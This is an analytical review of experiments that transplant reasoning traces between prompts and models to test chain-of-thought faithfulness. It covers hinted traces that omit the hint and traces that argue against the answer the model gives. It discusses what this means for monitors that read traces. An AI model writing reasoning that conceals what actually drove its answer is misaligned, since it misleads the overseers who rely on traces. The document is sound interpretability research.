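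Paul and colleagues' instruction to GPT-4 does not specify that the change should be small. The worked examples may have implied that it should be, and the manual check could remove questions that strayed too far. In arithmetic, replacing the numbers keeps the structure of the problem, and the experimenter can calculate the new answer. But the experimenter still has to check that the new answer differs from the old one and makes sense, for example that the baker does not sell more rolls than he baked.

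Multiple-choice questions make it easier to separate adoption from confusion if the options stay the same. Paul and colleagues show an OpenBookQA item that asks where the circulatory system brings oxygen from, with the brain, the feet, the stomach area and the chest as options. One could change the question to ask where the body begins to digest protein, which makes the stomach area the right answer. If the receiver then reads the digestion trace after the oxygen question, "the stomach area" indicates adoption, "the chest" indicates that it answered the original question, and the other two options indicate confusion.

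No alteration can remove the mismatch completely, because a trace that contains only true statements, addresses the original question and reasons validly leads to the original answer. A trace that leads to a different answer must fail in at least one of these respects. The Neptune trace is true and valid but doesn't address the question about Vulcan. The trace about 9 trays contradicts a number given in the question.

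Another option is to keep the question and put false facts in the trace. An illustration in the published version of Paul and colleagues' paper uses a trace in which Vulcan is the god of the sea. This trace fits the question about Vulcan better than the Neptune trace does, but it tests whether the receiver accepts a false statement. A receiver that has learned who Vulcan is has good reason to reject it.

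It isn't entirely clear which kind of trace produced the published effects. Paul and colleagues define the indirect effect using a trace for the altered question, but at that point the published version also refers to a prompt that asks for counterfactual steps to the original question. Their worked examples also use counterfactual steps to the original question. One asks whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA, and the altered trace contains the false claim that the party is registered there. GPT-4 kept its answer of no, while LLaMA-3-70B switched to yes.

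Another example is the question of whether a wandering albatross could fly from Bucharest to New York without a rest. According to the altered trace, the bird could not do so *if* the distance were more than 15,000 kilometres. The real distance is 7,670 kilometres, so this statement is compatible with the correct answer, yes. GPT-4 and ChatGPT switched to no, which the paper marks as a success. LLaMA-3-70B still answered yes, which the paper marks as a failure, although good reasoning supports that answer. It is therefore worth checking, before running an experiment, that each altered trace really leads to the answer assigned to it.

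### FRODO: training a model to follow altered traces

Paul and colleagues used counterfactual traces for training as well as testing. Their method, FRODO, trains one small model to write traces and another to answer from them. For the answering model, they have GPT-3 write a correct trace $r_w$ for each question $x$ and a counterfactual trace $r_l$ that leads to a different answer $y_l$. The counterfactual loss is $-\log P(y_l \mid x, r_l)$, which is small when the model gives the counterfactual answer after the counterfactual trace. Because the same question appears in training with two different answers, the model can't learn to answer from the question alone. On StrategyQA, the indirect effect for a 3-billion-parameter model was 32.2 with ordinary training on traces, 34.6 with FRODO without the counterfactual loss, and 39.9 with the full method. But the training rewards the same behaviour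 that the test measures, so a higher score shows that the model has learned to follow such traces and is little evidence of whether its own traces are faithful. The training also teaches the model to accept false facts when they appear in a trace.

### CASE: altered questions as a test

In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) use altered questions only for testing. They call a model faithful if the question affects the answer only through the trace. Under this definition, a faithful model that sees the Neptune question followed by the Vulcan trace should still answer no.

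Their test has DeepSeek-V3.2 write an altered question with a different answer, which they place before the trace that the receiver wrote for the original. The controlled direct effect, or CDE, is the share of answers that change:

$$\text{CDE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(z'_i, x_i) \neq \hat{y}(z_i, x_i)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of questions, $z_i$ is an original question, $z'_i$ is its altered version, $x_i$ is the receiver's own trace for $z_i$, and $\hat{y}$ is the receiver's answer. The bracket is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. A lower CDE counts as more faithful. Wang and colleagues take the name from Paul and colleagues, but the receiver wrote this trace itself, so the measure is closer to what Pearl calls a natural direct effect.

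Counting changed answers removes the need to choose an answer key, but the figures are not comparable with the accuracy losses from 2024. The count also does not show what the answers changed to, so it cannot distinguish cases where the receiver solved the altered question from cases where it became confused.

To measure the indirect effect, Wang and colleagues keep the question, have DeepSeek-V3.2 write a false trace for it, and again count the changed answers. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B changed 96.2% of its answers on ARC-Easy when given such a trace, but only 4.2% when dots replaced its own trace. The model evidently didn't need a trace to answer most of these questions, but it usually followed one that argued for a different option. A transplanted trace can therefore have a large effect even when the model hardly needs its own.

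CASE tries to reduce the question's direct influence on the answer in two ways. It trains the model to give the answer that a trace supports when the trace is counterfactual, when the question contains a misleading hint, and when the question is missing. An attention mask then prevents the model from reading the question directly while it writes its answer. The model can still read the trace and, on multiple-choice tests, the options.

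On ARC-Easy, CASE lowered the CDE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.358 to 0.002, which is one changed answer in 500. Most of the drop comes from the mask, which alone lowered the CDE to 0.018, while the training alone lowered it to 0.230. Because the mask stops the model from reading the question directly while answering, changes to the question should have little effect, so the near-zero CDE mostly confirms that the mask works. It also means that the model almost always gives the original question's answer, even when the question has changed. This does no harm while the trace fits the question, and accuracy stayed about the same, but it would be a serious fault if the model received the wrong trace.

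On StrategyQA, the CDE of the same model rose from 0.382 to 0.480. Wang and colleagues mask only 80% of the question there, because a model needs to know which statement to call true or false. When they varied this share, the CDE increased from 0.226 with no mask to 0.294 with half of the question masked and 0.650 with all of it masked. The measured direct influence was therefore strongest when the model could not directly read the question at all. They explain that hiding the statement makes it hard to answer consistently. If so, the CDE counts this instability as influence from the question. But random guessing would change only about half of the answers, so guessing alone does not explain 0.650. Some information about the altered question may still have reached the answer through the activations at the trace's positions, which the mask leaves in place.

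A further comparison suggests that the altered inputs differed in more than the question. Wang and colleagues tried deleting the question before the model answered, instead of masking it. With the question deleted and the trace fixed, altering the question should have had no effect, but 20.2% of the answers on ARC-Easy still changed. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain all of these changes, because the model was 93.8% accurate in this set-up, and two runs with that accuracy on the same input could disagree on at most 12.4% of questions. One possible cause is that DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes changed the answer options along with the question.

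Wang and colleagues checked the counterfactual traces they used for training. GPT-5.5 read 500 traces per dataset and arrived at the intended answer for at least 99.4% of them. They report no such check for the altered questions behind the CDE. If an altered question has the same answer as the original, a receiver that answers it correctly will appear to be following the old trace, so the CDE will be too low. Similarly, a separate model could answer each altered question without seeing any trace, and the experimenter could discard the pairs in which the answer or the options did not change as intended.

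## Taking the trace from a biased prompt

A trace from a biased prompt avoids the mismatch that altered questions cause, because the donor and the receiver get the same question and options. If the same model is both donor and receiver, the trace is also in the receiver's own style.

A smaller mismatch remains if the trace mentions the hint, such as a professor's opinion, because the receiver's prompt doesn't contain it. Experimenters avoid this by using traces that never mention the hint. These traces also matter most for monitoring, since a reader couldn't tell from them that there had been a hint. But they may be unusual, because open-weight reasoning models almost always begin by summarising the key points of the prompt and regularly mention the hint there, according to *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a forum post from July 2025. Traces that leave the hint out of this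 summary may also differ from the others in other ways.

### Cutting a hinted trace after every sentence

Macar and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The model answered each question 100 times with a professor's remark favouring a wrong option and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the remark made the model choose that option more often, by over 10 percentage points.

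They then took the hand-picked trace for each question, which never mentioned the hint, and truncated it after each sentence in turn. They placed each truncated trace after the question without the hint, sampled 100 continuations, and counted how many reached the hinted answer. A 30-sentence trace needs 3,000 continuations.

The hinted answer became more frequent as more of the trace was transplanted, usually in small steps rather than at a single sentence. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* reanalyzes the data and also transplants the traces into two smaller models. It reports that, averaged over 28 of the questions, the 14-billion-parameter model chose the hinted answer 30.3% of the time with none of the trace and 99.3% with all of it.

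The cuts help distinguish several ways a hint might work. If the hint made the model reason so badly that the same model would notice the flaw at once without the hint, the continuations would have rejected the transplanted sentences and the curve would have stayed low. If the hint acted only at the start, when the model frames the question, or only at the end, when it weighs the evidence, the curve would have risen mainly in that part of the trace.

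An average over many traces can look gradual even if each trace has one decisive sentence, as long as those sentences come in different places. Macar and colleagues therefore also plot ten traces individually, and anyone who repeats the experiment should do the same.

### Nudged reasoning

Macar and colleagues call this pattern nudged reasoning. A model makes many small choices as it writes a trace, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back over a step. On their account, the hint makes each of these choices slightly more likely to favour the hinted answer. The July 2025 post, which describes an earlier stage of the same experiment, illustrates this with a sentence that has a 5% chance of appearing without the hint and a 10% chance with it.

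Small biases in individual choices can add up to a large effect on the answer. Suppose a trace contains ten independent choices that can each favour B, and the model answers B if at least seven of them do. If each choice favours B half the time, the model answers B in 17% of runs. If a hint raises the chance to 60% per choice, the model answers B in 38% of runs, although no single choice looks odd.

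Some of the evidence for nudging comes from the wording of the traces. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reports that "Wait", a word these models often use when they start to reconsider a step, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint, and that "alternatively" and "maybe" also became rarer. A classifier given only word frequencies could tell hinted traces from unhinted ones with 65–75% accuracy. The researchers found that hints work partly by suppressing such corrections, but they had no evidence that this explains the whole effect.

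Hinted traces may be shorter, and a shorter trace would contain fewer instances of "Wait" even if the model reconsidered its steps at the same rate. In an example from *Reasoning Long Jump*, a forum post about the same model, the hinted trace used about 40% fewer tokens than the unhinted one. The rate of "Wait" per thousand words is therefore more informative than the number per trace.

Nudging is also limited by what the model can work out silently. To favour a sentence because it supports B, the model has to recognise that it supports B while computing the next few tokens, without writing the thought down. The July post concludes that silent nudges are poorly suited to complicated plans. They can still be hard to detect. In informal tests, the researchers showed hinted traces to other models and asked them to find the flaw in the logic. Smaller models found none, and even frontier models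 that could easily answer the question without the trace often agreed with the flawed reasoning.

A reader of the post objected that shortening a trace often leaves the answer unchanged, as Lanham and colleagues had found, so some of the text may only serve to obey the instruction to think step by step. The reply was that this is true for trivial questions, but that for others the trace is like checking a hunch, which can be worth doing even if it changes the answer in only 1–10% of similar cases. The reader accepted that point but was less convinced by the explanation of why biased traces sound plausible. According to the post, models learn a plausible style because it usually leads to correct answers. The reader pointed out that in a biased trace, plausible reasoning differs from productive reasoning, and the model tends to produce the plausible kind.

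### Nudging or rationalising

The main alternative is that the model settles on the hinted answer first and then writes a justification for it. *Reasoning Long Jump* leans towards this explanation. Its main example is a question about a facial nerve, with a black square next to the correct option, C. With the square in the prompt, the model was more likely to produce "C" as its next token from the start of the trace. The post calls this evidence inconclusive. Models trained to reason rarely write a bare option letter in the middle of a trace, even if they favour one, so this probability is a poor measure of which option they favour. Nudging would also make C somewhat more likely early on.

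The transplant curve measures how strongly the text moves a model without the hint toward B, so it doesn't show when the donor decided on B either. If the donor had decided immediately and then written a skilful case for B, the receiver would still move toward B step by step as it read more of the case.

The rate of hinted answers under the hinted prompt is more informative. Every run on a given prompt starts from the same internal computation, and the runs diverge only because the model samples different tokens. If only half of the hinted runs end in B, the model can't have been fully committed to B before it began to write. Macar and colleagues make a related point in favour of nudging. They note that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time in the work by Chua and Evans from which they took their prompts. One could also repeat the cuts with the hint still in the prompt.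 A model that commits early would then give the hinted answer almost every time after only a few sentences, while the curve for the plain prompt would still be low.

Macar and colleagues also looked for nudging where the bias came from a candidate's name. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview someone for a mid-level IT job. Only the name on each résumé changed, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They generated 500 traces for each version of eight résumés and grouped similar sentences together. They compared the traces for Black women with those for White men, the pair with the largest difference in decisions. Sentences that were more common for one group tended to shift the decision in that group's direction, with a modest correlation of 0.25. In a regression, differences in which kinds of sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on average, and the mediation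 was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

The 77.5% comes from a regression on sentences and decisions that occurred together, not from a transplant. The regression would also give weight to a sentence that merely accompanied a decision the model had reached in some other way. A transplant could test directly whether the sentences influence the decision. The experimenter would put a trace written for one name after the prompt with the other name, and change the names and pronouns in the trace to match.

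### Traces chosen for their answer

A complete trace chosen because it ended in the hinted answer will nearly always lead to that answer again, especially since its last sentences usually state it. The 99.3% is therefore mostly a result of the selection.

Selection also explains why the curve rises at all. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model ends at B when it has the plain question and the first $k$ sentences of a trace. If the model wrote the trace without a hint, the next sentence is as likely to help B as to hurt it, in the sense that the average of $p_{k+1}$ equals $p_k$. This changes once we keep only the traces that end in B. For a given beginning of the trace,

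$$E[\,p_{k+1} \mid \text{the trace ends in B}\,] = p_k + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_{k+1})}{p_k}$$

The added term can't be negative, so the curve must rise on average. For example, suppose B has a probability of 0.30, and the next sentence is equally likely to raise it to 0.40 or lower it to 0.20. Two thirds of the traces that end in B contain the sentence that raised it. The average probability of B after the next sentence, across all traces that end in B, is therefore 0.33, although no hint was involved.

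The natural control is therefore a set of unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer. Such traces should be easy to find, because the model gave the hinted answer in about 30 of the 100 unhinted runs per question. Macar and colleagues report no such comparison. The reanalysis has a control, but it uses unhinted traces that reached the correct answer, and only the smaller models received them.

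If the curves for hinted and unhinted traces coincided, the hint would seem to make an ordinary kind of mistaken reasoning more common without changing its content, which would fit the idea of nudging quite well. In the example with ten choices, a hinted trace in which seven choices favour B looks the same as an unhinted one in which seven do. If the hinted curve stayed lower until near the end, the hinted traces would probably contain weaker arguments that a model without the hint tends to doubt. Without the control, the experiment still supports the claim that these biased traces persuade a model that has no hint, but it can't show that the gradual rise is specific to hinted reasoning.

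The reanalysis also found that the 47 entries in the published data covered only 38 different questions, and that the duplicates had identical transplanted text. It gives the threshold for including a question as 15 percentage points, not the 10 stated in the paper. Neither detail changes the overall finding, but duplicates make the results look more consistent than they are, so it is worth removing them before computing medians or error bars.

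### Direct and indirect effects of three hints

Zaman and Srivastava computed both effects from complete traces and had the model answer immediately after each trace. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA, OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy. They also tested Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B on StrategyQA and OpenBookQA.

For each question, they picked the hinted option at random from those the model had not chosen on its own, and presented it in one of three ways. The professor hint was a sentence giving a Stanford professor's opinion. The metadata hint stated the answer in XML, a format for labelling data. The black-square hint used black squares to mark the correct answers in four worked examples and the hinted option in the actual question.

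With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three smaller models on all three tests. Neither the direct nor the indirect effect was consistently larger. The direct effect was larger for Gemma-3-4B on OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA and OpenBookQA. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata gives the answer away, so the model can adopt it and justify it afterwards, while the subtler squares influence the answer through the reasoning.

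Another of their tests gives some support to this explanation. They left the hint in the prompt, replaced the trace with three dots, and counted how often the model abandoned the hinted answer. They did this only for traces that, according to a judge model, did not acknowledge the hint's influence. The results for StrategyQA were:

| Receiver | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
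| Gemma-3-4B | 0 of 83 | 0 of 156 | 27 of 65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 of 68 | 22 of 57 | 23 of 78 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2 of 73 | 0 of 188 | 11 of 32 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 13 of 110 | 0 of 160 | 24 of 51 |

For three of these models, the metadata hint needed no help from the trace at all. With black squares, the models abandoned 29–47% of the hinted answers once the trace was gone. (Llama-3-8B wrote so many empty traces that few of its cases were usable.)

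If a model gives the same answer when dots replace its trace, the trace may still influence the answer when it is present. The results for CASE showed that a model can follow a trace it doesn't need.

Qwen-3-32B behaved differently from the other models. With the metadata hint, its indirect effect was negative on both tests, so the traces it wrote under the hint made the hinted answer less likely after the plain question than its ordinary traces did. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the traces of reasoning models may be suppressive when a hint is implicit. The drop can't exceed 50 percentage points, because the model preferred another answer after its ordinary trace, so the hinted answer started with a probability of at most 50%.

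Even a small negative effect is worrying here, because the metadata hint moved Qwen-3-32B to the hinted answer on 173 of 229 StrategyQA questions. The trace often seems to have pointed away from the hinted answer, but the model still gave that answer. Someone who read such a trace would predict the model's answer incorrectly, which is worse than not learning about the hint.

### Whether an unmentioned hint can act through the trace

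Zaman and Srivastava argue against the biased-prompt test, which counts a trace as unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. They say a trace compresses a complicated computation into a short text, so it may be incomplete without being false. They present the indirect effects as evidence that a trace can transmit a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. In the version published in July 2026, they say they do not claim that all traces are faithful, only that missing hint words do not prove unfaithfulness.

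A trace can have a positive indirect effect and still be a rationalisation. If a model adopts the hinted answer at once and then invents a persuasive argument for it, placing that argument after the plain question will raise the probability of the hinted answer. The effect therefore shows that the model relies on the text, but not that the text faithfully describes how the model reached its answer under the biased prompt.

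The critic can also object that the receiver could simply copy the answer stated at the end of the trace. The published examples close with sentences such as "So, the answer is: A) Yes", and Zaman and Srivastava describe no step that removes them before the swap. Copying would inflate the indirect effect. It would also shrink the direct effect, because the model would have to follow the hint against an unhinted trace that states a different answer. This makes the large direct effects of the metadata hint more impressive and the indirect effects of the professor hint less so. The negative effects for Qwen-3-32B are also hard to explain by copying, since a trace that stated the hinted answer should have made that answer more likely.

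Zaman and Srivastava also argue that hinted traces work partly by lowering the probability of the other options, not only by raising that of the hinted one. The difference between these two changes is weak evidence of a separate mechanism, because they would be equal and opposite if the options shared all of the probability. They can differ only because the model also assigns some probability to tokens that are not option letters.

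Their other argument for incompleteness is that a model often acknowledges the hint if it gets more attempts. They sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces acknowledges the hint, among those that end in the hinted answer. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B at $k = 16$. With metadata or black squares, it hardly rose for the smaller models. But a person who monitors a model usually sees only one trace, and the chance that a single trace acknowledges the hint can be much lower than 90%. If every trace had a 13% chance of acknowledging it, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time.

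These figures also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. The judge looked for a clear statement that the hint had influenced the answer, but in 100 traces that the researchers labelled by hand, it found only 31% of those that contained one. They therefore repeated the test with dots on traces that contained no hint words, and the pattern stayed much the same. For Qwen-3-32B on OpenBookQA with the professor hint, the judge classed 55 traces as not acknowledging the hint, but every trace contained hint-related words, so Zaman and Srivastava had to leave this combination out of the mediation analysis.

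### Answers that would have changed anyway

A model may reach the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. In the study by Macar and colleagues, the model gave the hinted answer about 30% of the time when there was no hint. Suppose a hint raises this to 41% on some question, just enough for the question to be included. If the hint never turns the model away from the hinted answer, about 73% of the hinted runs that reach this answer would have reached it anyway. A trace picked from these runs therefore probably contains ordinary mistaken reasoning, and leaving out a hint that made no difference is hardly unfaithful.

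A question can also get into the sample by chance. If the true rate is 30% both with and without the hint, two sets of 100 runs will differ by more than 10 points in the required direction about one time in twenty. It's safer to choose questions on which the hinted answer is rare without the hint and common with it. If the rate rises from 2% to 60%, at most one in 30 of the selected traces would have reached the answer anyway. The experimenter should also confirm the rise with runs that weren't used in the selection.

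Zaman and Srivastava use greedy decoding, which avoids such random differences between runs. But any added text can change an answer when the model is close to undecided, and on yes-or-no questions every such change is to the hinted answer. Adding a neutral remark of similar length, for example that a professor has read the question, would show how many answers change for this reason. Correcting for this could matter most where few answers changed. For example, with black squares, Llama-3.3-70B switched to the hinted answer on only 6 of 500 OpenBookQA questions.

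Another difficulty is that some hints are correct. Zaman and Srivastava choose the hinted option from those the model rejected, so whenever the model's first answer was wrong, the hinted option may be the right one. It is in three of their four published examples. In one, the model writes without the hint that the elements to the right of the zigzag line in the periodic table are metals. With black squares in the prompt, it correctly writes that they are nonmetals. A receiver that follows this second trace may be responding to the better chemistry, which the model might also have produced on a second attempt without a hint.

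Macar and colleagues avoid this by hinting only at wrong answers. An experimenter who wants to include correct hints should ask the model each question several times without the hint, discard any question on which it ever reaches the hinted answer, and report those results separately from the results for wrong hints.

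## Taking the trace from another model

A trace from another model can address the receiver's own question without mentioning a hint that is missing from the receiver's prompt. But the two models differ in style, knowledge and typical mistakes, and a transplant changes all of these at once.

Suppose the task is to find the stroke risk score of a 78-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes. Under a common scoring rule, being 75 or over adds two points and each condition adds one, so the score is 4. A small donor model might give only one point for age and get 3. If a larger receiver answers 4 after its own trace but 3 after the small model's, it has adopted the small model's mistake.

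Such a result shows how the receiver uses text put in place of its reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence about the reasoning the receiver writes itself. A receiver might know most of the answers before it starts to write, so that its own trace has little effect on them, and still follow a foreign trace to a different answer. Or it might depend on its own traces but largely disregard foreign ones, as ChatGPT seemed to do with GPT-4's on StrategyQA. A trace also doesn't have to be faithful to be useful to another model, as *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper finds that complete traces bring weaker receivers close to the donor's accuracy.

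### Agreement between models that share a trace

*Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) swapped traces among five open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The experiment used 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which require calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes. Each model wrote a trace for each question, and the researchers placed it between the thinking tags of the other models. They also built combined traces. Several models proposed short pieces of text, and another model repeatedly picked the piece that was least surprising under its own predictions.

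To reduce answer leakage, they had OpenAI's o4-mini delete every sentence that stated the final answer and leave the rest of the trace unchanged.

Sharing a trace raised the average proportion of questions to which two models gave the same answer from 25% to 66%. Pal and colleagues don't specify in the text whether single-donor or combined traces produced the 66%. A single model's greedy and sampled runs agreed on only 20% to about 50% of the questions, so two different models that read the same trace could agree more often than one model that reasons twice.

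At least 25 of the 66 percentage points of agreement were on wrong answers. The five models' average accuracy with a shared trace was never above 41%, and two models can't agree on the right answer more often than each of them is right.

Agreement on a wrong answer is more informative than agreement on a right one, because two models that both give the right value may both be able to calculate it without a shared trace. A clinical value can be wrong in many ways, so two models are unlikely to give the same wrong number by chance. They might still make the same mistake because their training data is similar. To exclude this, one can count only the questions that donor and receiver answer differently when each uses its own trace, and report how often the receiver switches to the donor's answer when given the donor's trace.

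The gain was much smaller on Instruction Induction, where a model is given five input-output pairs and has to describe the rule that connects them. Agreement rose from 54% to 62%. But the researchers scored these answers by similarity of wording, which gives partial credit to different rules described in similar words, so the two tests' percentages are not comparable.

Pal and colleagues' reinforcement learning results show why one should report agreement and accuracy separately. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MedCalc-Bench questions and gave the five receivers its traces from before and after training. The receivers' agreement rose from 11% to 39%, while their average accuracy stayed at about 30%. The traces from before training seem to have reduced agreement, since the receivers agreed on 25% of questions without a shared trace.

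### What remains after the answer is gone

Pal and colleagues also report accuracy with complete traces. Removing the answers mattered most for the smallest receiver, Nemotron-1.5B. This model answered 13% of the questions correctly with its own complete traces and 39% with GPT-OSS-20B's complete traces, but only 26% once o4-mini had removed the answers from the latter. About half of the apparent benefit of the better reasoning therefore came from the stated answer. The larger receivers' accuracy changed by only a few points in either direction, and differences that small mean little with 100 questions.

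Deleting the answer from a trace still leaves steps that the receiver can copy. In the stroke example, a trace that lists two points for age, one for blood pressure and one for diabetes leaves the receiver only the addition to do. If the receiver then answers 4, it has used the steps, but it may not have checked any of them against what it knows about the scoring rule.

### When a weaker model writes the trace

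The table shows each receiver's accuracy on MedCalc-Bench after o4-mini removed the answers. The first row is for an empty trace.

| Trace from | Nemotron-1.5B | OpenThinker-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B | DAPO-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| The receiver itself | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
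| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| DAPO-32B | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Weak models' traces lowered the accuracy of strong receivers. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.43 with its own trace and 0.24 with Nemotron-1.5B's. With the complete trace, including the stated answer, it scored 0.21, so copying that answer explains little of the drop.

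GPT-OSS-20B also did no better with its own trace than with an empty one. (Pal and colleagues ran it at its low reasoning setting, where it did best on this test.) Its own trace may still have corrected some answers and spoiled others. But the model lost almost half of its correct answers when given a poor trace from another model. The untuned Llama model in the CASE experiments showed the same pattern.

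The two weakest donors had different effects. With OpenThinker-7B's traces, all five receivers scored between 0.21 and 0.26, close to the donor's own 0.24, as expected if they adopted nearly all of its answers. With Nemotron-1.5B's traces, the scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.34, and the receivers that were stronger on their own mostly kept more of their accuracy. Perhaps Nemotron-1.5B's mistakes were easier to notice, or its traces left more of the calculation to the receiver. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell, because two receivers with the same score may have answered different questions correctly.

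Fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers rated some of the traces for clarity. They found GPT-OSS-20B's clearly harder to follow than DAPO-32B's, although the receivers' average accuracy was about the same with either donor (0.39 and 0.38). The sets of traces that produced more agreement between models also tended to get better ratings, but the survey covered only four sets, too few to establish much.

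### Traces that a model has deliberately corrupted

A weak model's trace is wrong only where the model happens to make a mistake. In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) instead had each donor rewrite its own correct trace so that it still looked plausible but led to a wrong answer. They gave the altered trace to receivers that had answered the question correctly on their own, and the original to receivers that had answered it wrongly.

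The paper's first version, from February 2026, combined repaired and overturned answers into a single "reusability" score, so a high score may mean that the donor's reasoning is helpful, that its corrupted reasoning is harmful, or both. A later, rewritten version reports the two separately for four donors and seven receivers. Corrupted traces overturned 49.2% of the receivers' correct answers on GSM8K and 40.4% on SVAMP, which both test arithmetic word problems. They overturned 29.9% on the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA and 27.9% on ARC. Correct traces repaired between 64.0% and 74.0% of the receivers' wrong answers.

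The two percentages come from different questions, so they don't show that the receivers can tell good reasoning from bad. The corrupted traces went only to receivers that had already answered correctly, and so probably had some relevant knowledge, while the correct traces went to receivers that had room to improve.

The corruption also often failed. When asked to corrupt its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 often returned a correct trace instead, and about a quarter of the corrupted traces the researchers checked were incoherent. Both problems lower the share of overturned answers without showing that the receivers resist corrupted reasoning. However, the researchers prompted the receivers to use the trace, which probably made them more likely to follow it than if it had replaced their own reasoning.

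On GSM8K, the share of overturned answers varied by 66 percentage points between donors and by 35 between receivers. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that harm depends mostly on the donor. But DeepSeek-R1 was the least harmful donor on every test, so its refusals must account for part of the spread between donors. A cleaner experiment would have one model corrupt all the traces and another confirm that each leads to the intended wrong answer.

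The percentages also rest on very different numbers of questions. Gemma2-2B answered 40 of the GSM8K questions correctly on its own, so there were only 40 answers to overturn, compared with 456 for Phi4-14B. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the results, because the pattern was much the same on 250 newly written questions in the style of each test.

Larger receivers were not reliably more resistant to corrupted traces. Phi4-14B resisted them best on all four tests, ahead of Llama3.1-70B, which is five times its size.

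### Hinted traces in two smaller models

*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* tests whether a model follows another model's trace only if the trace is sound, or at least unbiased. This unreviewed, single-author study used 36 questions, so its figures are only suggestive. The author took the hinted traces that Macar and colleagues had collected from the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and placed them after the plain questions in two smaller models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B shares the donor's lineage, since both were trained on outputs from the large DeepSeek-R1 model. Qwen3-1.7B was trained differently.

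As a control, the author repeated the experiment with traces that the 14-billion-parameter model had written without a hint and that ended in the correct answer. The table shows how often each receiver chose the answer that the trace led to.

| Receiver | Kind of trace | Without the trace | With the whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | Hinted | 0.287 | 0.925 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | Correct | 0.334 | 0.907 |
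| Qwen3-1.7B | Hinted | 0.306 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correct | 0.364 | 0.841 |

Both receivers followed correct traces about as strongly as hinted ones, so there is no sign that the hinted traces were especially persuasive or that either model detected the bias in them. Both sets of traces still contained their answers, so some of the effect may again be copying.

The control also helps to rule out a shortage of reasoning space as the explanation. A long transplant uses up part of the space a model has for reasoning, and a model that runs short might make more mistakes. But a shortage alone would not push the answers towards the hinted option after one kind of trace and towards the correct option after the other.

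### Resistance and what the receiver already believed

Qwen3-1.7B's average of 0.771 is a poor description of what it did on any single question. It followed most hinted traces almost completely and resisted others almost completely. The author sorted the 35 questions that both experiments had in common by how the model responded:

| Qwen3-1.7B's response | Questions | Hinted answer, no trace | Hinted answer, hinted trace | Correct answer, no trace | Correct answer, correct trace |
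|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted the hinted trace, followed the correct one | 7 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Followed the hinted trace, resisted the correct one | 6 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Followed both | 18 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Unclear | 4 | – | – | – | – |

If resistance came from good judgement, the model should have resisted bad traces and followed good ones. On the six questions in the second row, it did the opposite. The author concludes that resistance reflects what the receiver already believed, whether or not that belief was right.

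The table supports a slightly different version of this. Qwen3-1.7B seems to have followed traces to any answer it sometimes gave without one, but not traces to answers it almost never gave. On the six questions where, according to the author, it already believed the hinted answer, it chose that answer only 34% of the time without a trace. That is less than the 41% on the questions where it followed both traces. The six questions differ in that the model almost never gave the correct answer on its own. Similarly, on the seven questions in the first row, it almost never gave the hinted answer on its own.

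The adoption rate will tend to be higher if the receiver sometimes reaches the donor's answer without help than if it never does. A fair comparison of two receivers therefore needs questions on which both reach the donor's answer unaided at a similar rate. Differences in this starting rate could also explain some of the gap that Aggarwal and colleagues found between corrupted and correct traces, because a receiver that reliably answers correctly on its own gives a low probability to the wrong answer.

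The small DeepSeek model also followed both kinds of trace more often than Qwen3-1.7B did, on 29 of the 35 questions compared with 18. The author offers two explanations. First, the questions may favour the DeepSeek model. Macar and colleagues picked questions on which a hint could sway the 14-billion-parameter model, and a smaller model with the same teacher may be easy to sway on the same questions. Second, distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, may leave it less inclined towards particular answers of its own, so that it would follow almost any trace.

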